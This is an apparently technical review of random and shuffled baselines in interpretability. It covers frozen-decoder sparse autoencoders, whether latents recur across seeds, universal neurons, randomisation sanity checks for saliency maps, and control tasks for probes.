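### Scores that ignore the decoder

Probing and automated interpretability scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder alone determines. In a frozen-decoder SAE the encoder is fully trained, so good scores show that an encoder can learn useful detectors with a random decoder, not that the random directions themselves are meaningful.

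Chanin demonstrated this with an existing SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One copy kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder, so each latent contributed another latent's direction. A second copy had random weights throughout, with a threshold chosen to keep the number of active latents the same.

| SAE | Probing, 5 latents | Automated interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
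| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random encoder and decoder | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruined causal editing but had no measurable effect on the other two scores. Editing can fall below 0.5 because a bad reconstruction also damages facts that should stay the same. With everything random, all three scores clearly dropped, but Chanin warns that someone could still mistake the probing accuracy of 0.744 for that of a weak but meaningful SAE. The useful baseline for the original SAE is therefore 0.744, not the 0.5 of random guessing.

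For these two scores, the frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline, and it does worse than the trained SAE. Its probing accuracy is still well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance. A random encoder direction can happen to lie slightly closer than others to the direction along which the model represents a concept. It then helps detect that concept in new text, even though the SAE has not learned the concept's direction. The false positives in the dead salmon, by contrast, should disappear on new data.

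Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) tested the match between encoder and decoder in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*. They applied the same random reordering of the latents to every input, so that each latent's activation multiplied another latent's decoder direction. The number of active latents and their values stayed the same. When inserted into GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the shuffled reconstructions damaged all three models' predictions substantially more than the unshuffled ones did.

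The three-arrow cloud shows why this has to happen. If the first arrow's activation multiplies the second arrow, the second's multiplies the third, and the third's multiplies the first, every point lands on the wrong arrow. Explained variance falls from 1 to −2, far below the 0 that always guessing the average would give. The activations are as sparse as before, so sparsity alone is not enough for a good reconstruction.

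Passing this test is weak evidence about features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that a learned dictionary could be sensitive to shuffling without being interpretable. A frozen-decoder SAE should also pass, because its encoder has learned to work with a particular set of random directions. The test can therefore rule out SAEs with mismatched encoders and decoders, but it can't be used to distinguish learned directions from random ones.

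### Descriptions that fit any text

An interpretability score can also be high because a latent is active on almost everything. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) checked for this by swapping descriptions. The study applied an SAE with 65,536 latents for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a random dictionary of the same size and the model's own neurons to descriptions of clinical trials. A language model named each latent and then wrote new passages to fit the name. The initial score was the share of those passages on which the latent was strongly active.

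Shen then scored each latent on passages written for a different latent's name. A latent that responds specifically to its own concept should score close to zero. The SAE latents scored 2 to 4%, but the neurons and random directions scored 36 to 66%. Much of the apparent accuracy of the random directions' descriptions therefore came from background activity. A measure that compares passages for the latent's own name with passages for other names corrects for this. On the task of predicting whether a trial would be completed, the SAE still did modestly better by this measure, scoring 0.76 against 0.71 for random directions, where 0.5 is chance.

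In another of the study's comparisons on the same task, a second language model could use the name to identify a latent's active passages for 46% of the SAE latents and 20% of the random directions. However, the SAE latents came from a list that had already passed a similar naming test, while the random directions had not been filtered this way, which may explain part of the gap.

A comparison with expert labels avoids the problem. Experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy, in the entry criteria of 1,000 trials. For each attribute, Shen chose the best latent using half of the trials and tested it on the other half. The SAE had a latent with an F1 above 0.5 for 58 attributes, compared with 19 for the random dictionary and 5 for the neurons. Having more candidates to choose from helps an SAE against neurons, but it cannot explain the SAE's lead over the random dictionary,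 which had the same number. This is good evidence that the learned encoder directions isolate concepts better than random ones, though it comes from one SAE at one layer.

This advantage hardly showed in prediction accuracy. A classifier using 162 SAE latents predicted with 64.8% accuracy whether a trial would be completed, and one using 162 random directions reached 62.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many random directions together can carry the same information as a few learned ones, so a task that combines many latents is a poor test of whether each one represents a concept.

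### Other kinds of decomposition

All of these experiments use SAEs, and their results may not carry over to related methods. A transcoder learns to predict the output of part of a network from its input, using a few active latents. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct activations from several layers or models. Korznikov and colleagues say their frozen baselines would work for both, but they did not test this and do not claim that the gaps would be the same.

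Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights instead of its activations, would need a different baseline. If the method requires its components to add up to the network's actual weights, a researcher can't just freeze random components, because they would add up to a different network. A fair baseline would randomly split the actual weights into parts that still add up to the original.

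## Do the same components come back under a different random seed?

Only some components recur under a different seed. Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differ only in their seed often share about half of their latents, though published figures range from under 2% to over 90%. The recurring latents contribute most of the reconstruction. Many of the others seem to be different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. A recurring latent is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but it may not reflect anything the network learned, because the input text or the method can also make separate runs agree.

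### Matching latents from two runs

The latents of an SAE have no natural order. Swapping latents 5 and 900, along with their encoder and decoder directions, doesn't change the SAE's reconstructions. Researchers therefore have to match latents between runs, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.

The simplest rule picks the most similar partner for each latent, so two latents can end up with the same partner. The Hungarian method instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latents A and B from one run have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with latent C from another run, and of 0.3 and 0.1 with latent D. The simple rule matches both A and B to C. The Hungarian method matches A to D and B to C, because 0.3 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. This gives A a poor partner, even though A is more similar to C than B is. Such conflicts are rare in practice.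 *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two rules gave almost the same set of matched latents.

Most studies count a pair as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7, a fairly loose standard that allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, adopted this threshold after finding that the similarities fell into a high group and a low group. They also match the encoder directions separately, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Studies that check only the decoder tend to report more matches.

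Other researchers report the average similarity of all matched pairs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAE research should make consistency between runs a standard criterion. They measured an average of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. This average is not comparable with a share of matched latents, because it can mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80 and passes, or that 60% of the pairs are identical and the other 40% have a similarity of 0.5 and fail.

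### How well random directions match

In 768 dimensions, a given direction's best match among 16,384 random directions has a similarity of about 0.14, or four times the standard deviation of 0.036. The probability that at least one pair from two such random dictionaries reaches 0.7 is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Chance matches are much more likely if activations vary mainly in a few dimensions and both SAEs place their directions there. The best match among 16,384 random directions has a similarity of about 0.53 in 50 dimensions and about 0.76 in 20. In the 20-dimensional case, most latents would pass the 0.7 threshold even if the two dictionaries had only that subspace in common.

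Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked the chance level by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries before matching them. No pair reached 0.7. The rotation keeps the angles within the dictionary but turns its directions away from the region where the activations vary most. This control therefore rules out chance matches between arbitrary directions, but not matches that arise only because both dictionaries' directions lie in that region. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations would be a stricter test.

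### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and 42% of their latents had a counterpart in the other SAE. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. On average, 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent independently had a 42% chance of a match in each of the other SAEs, only about 1% would have no match in all eight. Some latents are therefore much more reproducible than others, and the number of matches for the less reproducible ones grows only slowly with more runs.

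Some of the latents that appear in only one run are easy to interpret. One is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in the detection test. Its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other run was only 0.10. Shared latents score better on average, but a latent with a good description may not recur.

Larger SAEs generally agree less across seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of latents in SAEs with 512 latents, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with 15 latents to classify steps of reasoning and found an average match rate of 93.3% across five seeds. Larger SAEs have room for rarer patterns, and Paulo and Belrose found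 that latents missing from every other run tended to be rarely active.

Two experiments on the same layer of Pythia-70M gave very different results. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of an SAE's 8,192 latents had matches in both of two other runs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used 16,384 latents and found that under 10% had a match by decoder direction, and under 2% by Paulo and Belrose's stricter definition. Differences in training may explain much of this gap. Of the latents that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. The share of latents that recur therefore depends as much on how the SAEs are trained as on the network.

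Two SAEs can also agree because they started from the same random directions. Suppose that in both runs, each direction keeps a similarity of 0.85 with its starting point. Even if the two runs change the directions in unrelated ways, the final directions have a similarity of about 0.85², or 0.72, and count as matches. Paulo and Belrose warn of this problem in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The collection's developers told them that every SAE in it started from the same seed. An earlier study had matched latents from neighbouring layers in this collection, and Paulo and Belrose think its results probably depend on the shared seed.

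Most seed studies keep the order of the training data fixed. Lim and colleagues expect this to make their runs easier to match, so varying the order as well as the seed might lower the published shares of components that recur.

### Which latents recur

Comparing only two runs cannot distinguish a latent that nearly always recurs from one that recurred by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. They call latents that recur in at least 95% of runs stable, and those that recur in at most 5% unstable.

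About 52% of the latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and the remaining 38% fell in between. The average latent recurred in about three quarters of runs. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents and sets of unstable latents four times as large, to compensate for unstable latents being active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents). Removing the unstable latents still reduced explained variance only slightly and did little damage to GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones harmed both much more.

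Stable and unstable latents also respond to different kinds of patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

### Two runs can find the same plane but different latents

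An unstable latent may belong to a structure that every run finds but splits into latents differently. In the three-arrow cloud from the first section, every point lies on one of three arrows, 120 degrees apart. An SAE with three latents and one active at a time can reconstruct this cloud perfectly only if its decoder directions are the three arrows, so every run that achieves perfect reconstruction finds the same latents.

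Now suppose that the points are spread evenly over all directions in the plane and that two latents can be active at once. Every point lies between two of the three arrows and is an exact combination of those two, even if all three arrows are turned together by any angle. A real encoder only approximates these combinations, but it does so equally well at every angle, so the angle depends on the seed. If two runs end up 60 degrees apart, every latent's best match has a similarity of 0.5. Under the 0.7 rule, the runs then share no latents, although both have found the same plane.

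Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect, called basis ambiguity, with artificial data. They placed 80 features in independent directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 independent features in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the other 20 recurred in only about a quarter of runs.

The unstable latents in GPT-2 behave somewhat similarly. Gerasimov and colleagues computed the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents, and these directions accounted for the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as for that run's own. The unstable latents also had a lower effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions uses. It was 59 to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents.

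This is weaker evidence than the artificial example. An effective rank of 450 to 500 is far above the two dimensions of a plane, and a subspace that large captures much of any set of directions. There are also only about a fifth as many unstable latents as stable ones, and a smaller set has a lower effective rank even when its directions are random. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that basis ambiguity explains every unstable latent.

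Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions of the dictionary were more stable. They had expected the opposite, because basis ambiguity suggests that latents should be less stable where there are more ways to divide up a region. They measured crowding as a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the more crowded one was the stable one 82% of the time. Combining crowding with five other measurements from a single run raised this to 87%, while activation frequency alone gave 61%.

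A latent in a crowded region might have a match above the threshold just because more candidates are nearby in the other run, so Lim and colleagues compared activity as well as directions. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was typically at most 0.03, which is good evidence that the matches are real. Their method can be used to guess which latents will recur without training more SAEs, but it only predicts the result of the seed test and gives no new information about what the network has learned.

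### Do matched latents do the same thing?

Similar decoder directions do not guarantee that two latents are active on the same inputs. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together, even when both SAEs reconstruct their inputs perfectly.

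A latent can also correspond to only part of another. Suvorikova and colleagues compare whole dictionaries with optimal transport, a method that distributes each latent's share of the total activity among similar latents in the other SAE. In a very small language model trained on children's stories, two latents from different seeds were both active on "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 99% of the first latent's activity to the second, but this covered only 55% of the second latent's activity, a difference that a one-to-one match would have hidden.

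*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched latents have the same effect on the outputs of two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer, separately removed that of its match in an SAE trained with a different seed, and compared the resulting changes in the output. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

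As a control, Li shuffled the matches, so that each latent received the partner of another latent from the same SAE.

| Network and layer | Latents per SAE | Matched pairs that pass, of 512 | Shuffled pairs that pass, of 1,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 54 | 0 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 230 | 0 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 356 | 0 |

None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, but this baseline is easy to beat because two arbitrary latents rarely do the same thing. Li also added it after seeing the main results. In a more informative control, planned in advance, Li matched latents to those of SAEs with frozen random decoder directions, like the ones in the previous section. None of those pairs passed either.

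In the full sample for layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 of 2,560 pairs matched closely, with encoder and decoder similarities both above 0.7, but 208 of these still failed because their effects were clearly different. Researchers who want to edit a network with a latent from another run therefore need to test its effect, at least in vision networks. Li did not test language models, where a different share of pairs may pass.

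A finding about a network can hold even when individual latents do not recur. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to networks that solve physical equations. Directions from different SAE seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how concentrated the causal effects were was stable across network seeds.

### Training methods that raise stability

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that two dictionaries are identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if three conditions hold. Both dictionaries must reconstruct the data perfectly with at most *k* active latents, no two such sparse codes may produce the same output, and the data must cover enough combinations of latents. The number of examples in the theorem is *k* times the square of the number of ways to choose *k* latents, or about 10²⁰⁰ for 16,384 latents and *k* = 32. Fewer examples may be enough in practice,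 but the theorem does not guarantee that a real SAE's dictionary is unique.

Results differ on which type of SAE is most consistent. On artificial data with 16 features, Song and colleagues found an average similarity to the true features of 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for a standard SAE with a sparsity penalty, though the TopK SAE had the advantage of using the correct number of active features. On real activations, Paulo and Belrose found penalty-based SAEs more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same for GPT-2, where 81% of the latents in a penalty-based SAE were stable, compared with 52% for TopK at about the same sparsity. However, the penalty-based SAE explained less of the variance (0.83, compared with 0.89 for TopK).

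*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the instability to the encoder, which estimates the sparse code in a single step. Its method, ConSDL, instead searches for the best sparse code for each input before every update of the decoder. In two vision networks and two small language models, the average similarity between runs was 0.84, which was 18% higher than the average of six types of SAE but only 2% higher than the best of them. Agreement in the latents' activity improved more, by 13% over the best alternative.

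An experiment with ConSDL shows that duplicate latents can raise consistency between runs. ConSDL includes a penalty that discourages latents from pointing in nearly the same direction. Removing the penalty raised similarity between runs on one vision network from 0.78 to 0.85, but the dictionary of 12,288 latents then contained 5,564 duplicates. A high consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without a count of duplicates.

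The recurrence rate also depends on how many latents survive training. Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, and the share of surviving latents that recurred by the strict definition rose from below 2% to about 35%. In one setting, however, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents survived. The number of recurring latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller proportional increase than the increase in the share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, but they did not compare the penalized SAE with an ordinary SAE of that size.

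Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the ones most likely to recur. After brief further training, this dictionary of mostly stable latents reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, as measured by explained variance. The method requires several complete training runs.

### Agreement does not prove learning

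Runs with different random seeds can agree even when the data contains no signal. EMD returns almost the same sequence of periods from every series of white noise, and PCA finds the same cosines in every long, high-dimensional random walk.

The design of an SAE can also make different runs more similar. Archetypal SAEs do this by building their decoder directions from a reference set of points taken from the data. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the resulting stability to the initialisation and to how researchers measured it. If two runs share reference points and their directions stay close to those points, the directions will match regardless of what the runs learn.

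The input text could also produce stable latents in an untrained network, since even a random network gives each token a consistent direction. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply over a wide range of matching thresholds, although the latents could still get high scores on detection, an automated measure of interpretability. In this experiment, stability distinguished the trained network from the random one, which detection scores would not have done.

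The result may depend on the size of the SAE. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE with 16,384 latents cannot give each token its own latent, and different seeds may group the tokens differently. An SAE with more latents than tokens might find the same single-token latents in a random network under every seed.

The seed test and the random-network test therefore answer different questions, and their results can combine in four ways.

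| | Similar latent in a random network | No similar latent in a random network |
|---|---|---|
| Stable across seeds | The text or the method can explain the latent, as with a latent for one common token. The trained network may still use it. | Training probably created the structure. This is the best candidate for a learned feature, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses it. |
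| Unstable across seeds | The latent is probably an arbitrary way to divide up structure that the text or the method supplies. | Training may have created a region without a preferred set of directions, or a rare pattern that some runs miss. |

To place a latent in this table, a researcher has to compare its activity in the two networks on the same text. Decoder directions can't be compared because a random network's activation space has different axes. A latent without a match in either test may still be worth keeping if the subspace around it recurs across seeds but has no counterpart in the random network.

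### Different seeds of the network itself

Retraining an SAE on the same network with a new seed shows how reliably SAEs describe that network. Testing whether retraining the network itself would produce the same components requires networks trained from different seeds.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they correlated its activations over 100 million tokens with those of every neuron in each other model, and kept the highest correlation per model. Some correlation is inevitable because all the models processed the same text, and the best match among tens of thousands of neurons will look fairly similar by chance.

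Gurnee and colleagues used a baseline that accounts for both effects. They replaced the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of those neurons, which roughly amounts to rotating the layer's axes. The mixtures contain the same information about the text, and there are just as many candidates, but no mixture corresponds to a single neuron. For each neuron, they subtracted its best correlation with a mixture from its best correlation with a real neuron, and called it universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

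Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar for Pythia-160M and was 4.2% for GPT-2 small. Universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. One, for example, is active when the previous token contains a comma. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, but the baseline makes it unlikely that shared text alone explains these neurons.

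The networks may have learned the same features despite the low share. The rotated baseline tests only whether individual neurons are special, so a feature spread over many neurons would fail this test even if every network learned it.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons, those that recur across seeds, through the training of five models. They appeared early, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions, so in this case there is evidence that the models use these neurons as well as evidence that the neurons recur.

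Larger structures may recur more reliably than individual neurons. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares two-dimensional maps of how four small language models, trained from different seeds, respond to different patterns in text. The overall layout was similar in all four, but one step in the development of a group of spacing tokens occurred in only two. These maps also come from an adaptive method, so their similarity needs its own baseline.

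Comparisons of language models trained from different seeds used to be rare because training many models is expensive. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. The runs also differ in the order of their training data, which most SAE seed studies keep fixed. Researchers can use them to test whether a component recurs and to measure how much two models differ by chance, which is the baseline for any claim about the effects of fine-tuning.

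## What do random weights and shuffled labels reveal about saliency maps and probes?

Some saliency maps look almost the same whether a network's weights are learned or random, and simple classifiers can predict sentiment or parts of speech from the activations of an untrained language model. Researchers knew of both problems years before the experiments on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They have since examined the tests themselves and found that the results can depend on the task, the similarity measure and the order in which the layers' weights are randomized.

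### What a saliency map is

A saliency map scores each part of an input, usually each pixel of an image, by how much it affects a network's output. It splits one prediction into contributions from pixels, much as an SAE splits an activation into contributions from latents. The simplest map is the gradient, which measures how much the score of a class such as "dog" would change if a pixel became slightly brighter.

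A network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two pixels has the gradient (w₁, w₂), which depends only on the weights. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). A black pixel has a value of 0, so these methods give it a score of 0 whatever the weights are.

Other methods modify the gradient to get clearer pictures:

- Integrated gradients averages the gradient while the image fades in from a blank one, then multiplies the average by the image.
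- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation works backwards through the layers like the ordinary gradient, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU.
- GradCAM makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Guided GradCAM multiplies this heatmap by the guided backpropagation map to add detail.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps change when a network loses what it has learned. They used Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. Starting at the output, they replaced the weights with random ones layer by layer until all were random, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. After each step they compared the new map with the original. They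 also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact.

The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed the same however many layers were random. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the guided backpropagation map is virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights, so it is no evidence of which features the trained network uses.

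For integrated gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input, Adebayo and colleagues got different results depending on which of four similarity measures they used. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one by signed score and the other by absolute value. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the maps, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The other three measures still showed similarity, and a bird in the photograph remained recognisable in the map.

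Suppose, for example, that an image has 80 black pixels and 20 bright ones, and that we multiply it by two unrelated sets of random numbers, which stand in for gradients. Both products are zero at the same 80 pixels. If we rank the pixels by absolute value, the two maps have a rank correlation of about 0.98, even though the gradients have nothing in common. If we keep the signs, the expected correlation is zero. Adebayo and colleagues checked their measures by comparing real maps with pure noise and found similarities very close to zero, but this check can't detect similarity that two maps share because they come from the same image.

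A network with a single convolutional layer suggests a different explanation for guided backpropagation. The layer applies the same 3 × 3 grid of weights around every pixel, followed by a ReLU, and the network adds up the results. Each pixel feeds into nine ReLUs, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the weights connecting it to the active ones. In an area of uniform brightness, either all nine are active or none is, so the gradient is constant. It can change only near an edge, whether the weights are random or learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, a simple image-processing program that uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

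### Shuffling the training labels

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it differs from the trained network in many ways at once. To isolate the link between images and labels, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on the shuffled data. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training data by memorising it, but did no better than guessing on new images. If a saliency method explains why a network connects images with their labels, its maps should change when that connection is arbitrary.

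The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the GradCAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as relevant. In the integrated gradients maps, many scores changed sign but the digit stayed clearly visible, so a viewer could mistake the map for a sensible explanation.

The comparison tests the saliency method, not the network. Even a network trained on shuffled labels has to process a digit's shape to memorise its label, so some similarity between the maps may be correct.

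### Does the verdict depend on the task?

A saliency method may fail the random-weights test because the images are too simple. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit on an empty background. A correct map of the trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may highlight it too because there is nothing else to highlight. ImageNet, the photo collection used to train Inception v3, has a similar problem because many of its photos show one centred object.

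In statistical terms, the task is a confounder. It determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses for the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between the maps over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map for image *x*, Mₜ is a network trained on task *t*, and M′ is a random network. In the original test, *t* is always an ordinary task, such as naming the digit.

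They then designed tasks for which they knew what the map should look like. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name the object that belonged to a given group of five classes. Guided backpropagation passes by this standard, because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one.

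These results show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. The evidence is mostly example maps judged by eye. Adebayo and colleagues warn against this kind of judgement, though here the correct answer was known in advance. The results also don't help someone who applies the method to an ordinary photograph. If a random network gives the same map, the map is not evidence of learning, whether the cause is the method or the photograph. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass on suitable tasks.

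Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that the conclusions for images do not apply directly to text. They also confirmed that multiplying by the input brings the input's structure into the map, which makes maps similar regardless of the weights.

### Noise passes the test

SSIM has a flaw that favours noisy methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start from its formula for a patch of two maps A and B:

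SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

The μ's are the average scores in the patch, the σ²'s are their variances, σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the variances are equal and much larger than C₂, the second factor is the correlation between the maps. Two maps of random numbers have a correlation of about zero, so a method that ignores the network and returns noise gets the best possible score.

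This casts doubt on the methods that passed the randomisation test. Gradients in ReLU networks have noise-like statistics, so a gradient map may change after randomisation partly because it is noisy. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can't separate the effect of randomising the network from the amount of noise in the map.

### What survives when only the top layers are random

Randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If these layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, whether their weights are learned or random. An accurate map should therefore give that pixel a low score before and after randomisation. In one of Binder and colleagues' examples, the surface of a lake was irrelevant in both cases.

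Large activations tend to survive as well. Suppose that a neuron with random weights receives two equally large groups of positive activations, and that those in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. Binder and colleagues derive the probability that the group of small activations contributes at least as much as the group of large ones, in cases where the large ones contribute positively:

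P = 1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π

Here K, the ratio of the activations, is 10, and γ, the square root of the ratio of the group sizes, is 1. The probability is about 3%, compared with 25% if all activations are equal. The regions of an image that strongly activate the last intact layer are therefore likely to dominate the map even when all the layers above that layer have random weights.

Networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, lose even less. When Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer of ResNet-34, an image-recognition network with such connections, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore hardly change. If a method's map changes more, which the randomisation test counts as better, the method must be adding noise or leaving something out.

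None of this explains why guided backpropagation is insensitive to complete randomisation, which leaves no learned layer in place. Binder and colleagues do have other evidence in its favour. They blurred the 30 regions that each method ranked highest and measured how much the network's prediction suffered. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that works backwards through the layers, did more damage than blurring those chosen by the gradient methods. However, blurring the edges of the main object is likely to harm any image classifier, and the comparison did not include an edge detector, so it's unclear how much of this success requires any information about the network.

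### What revised tests recommend

Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether randomising the network affects the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest ignoring pixels that the lower layers do not respond to and excluding anything that passes through skip connections, but admit that these corrections depend on the architecture.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two other versions of the test. Smooth MPRT reduces the effect of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when the whole network is randomized, instead of comparing maps. This avoids the flaws of similarity measures but tests something different, because a map can become more complex without its most important regions moving.

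Recent papers have adopted some of this advice. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which introduces a new saliency method, leaves out SSIM and reports the similarity after complete randomisation. But one of its two remaining measures is the rank correlation of absolute values, which can be high just because both maps come from the same image. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of a network and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting saliency results, calls the two tests of Adebayo and colleagues necessary but not sufficient. Passing them is not always necessary, though, because a correct map can stay similar if the task is simple or the network's output barely changes.

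### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. If a probe correctly labels the part of speech of 97% of words, the network may represent grammar. Alternatively, the probe may use the activations only to recognise the word "dog", having learned from labelled training examples that "dog" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. In their control task, each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, gets a random label. "Dog" might be labelled a verb, and it keeps that label wherever it occurs. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

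selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe trained to predict 45 part-of-speech labels from ELMo, a 2018 language model, reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. This larger probe could have memorised the real labels, though its low selectivity does not prove that it did. Its extra 0.1 points of accuracy are therefore not evidence that ELMo encodes more grammar than the linear probe found.

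Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular technique that switches off random units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

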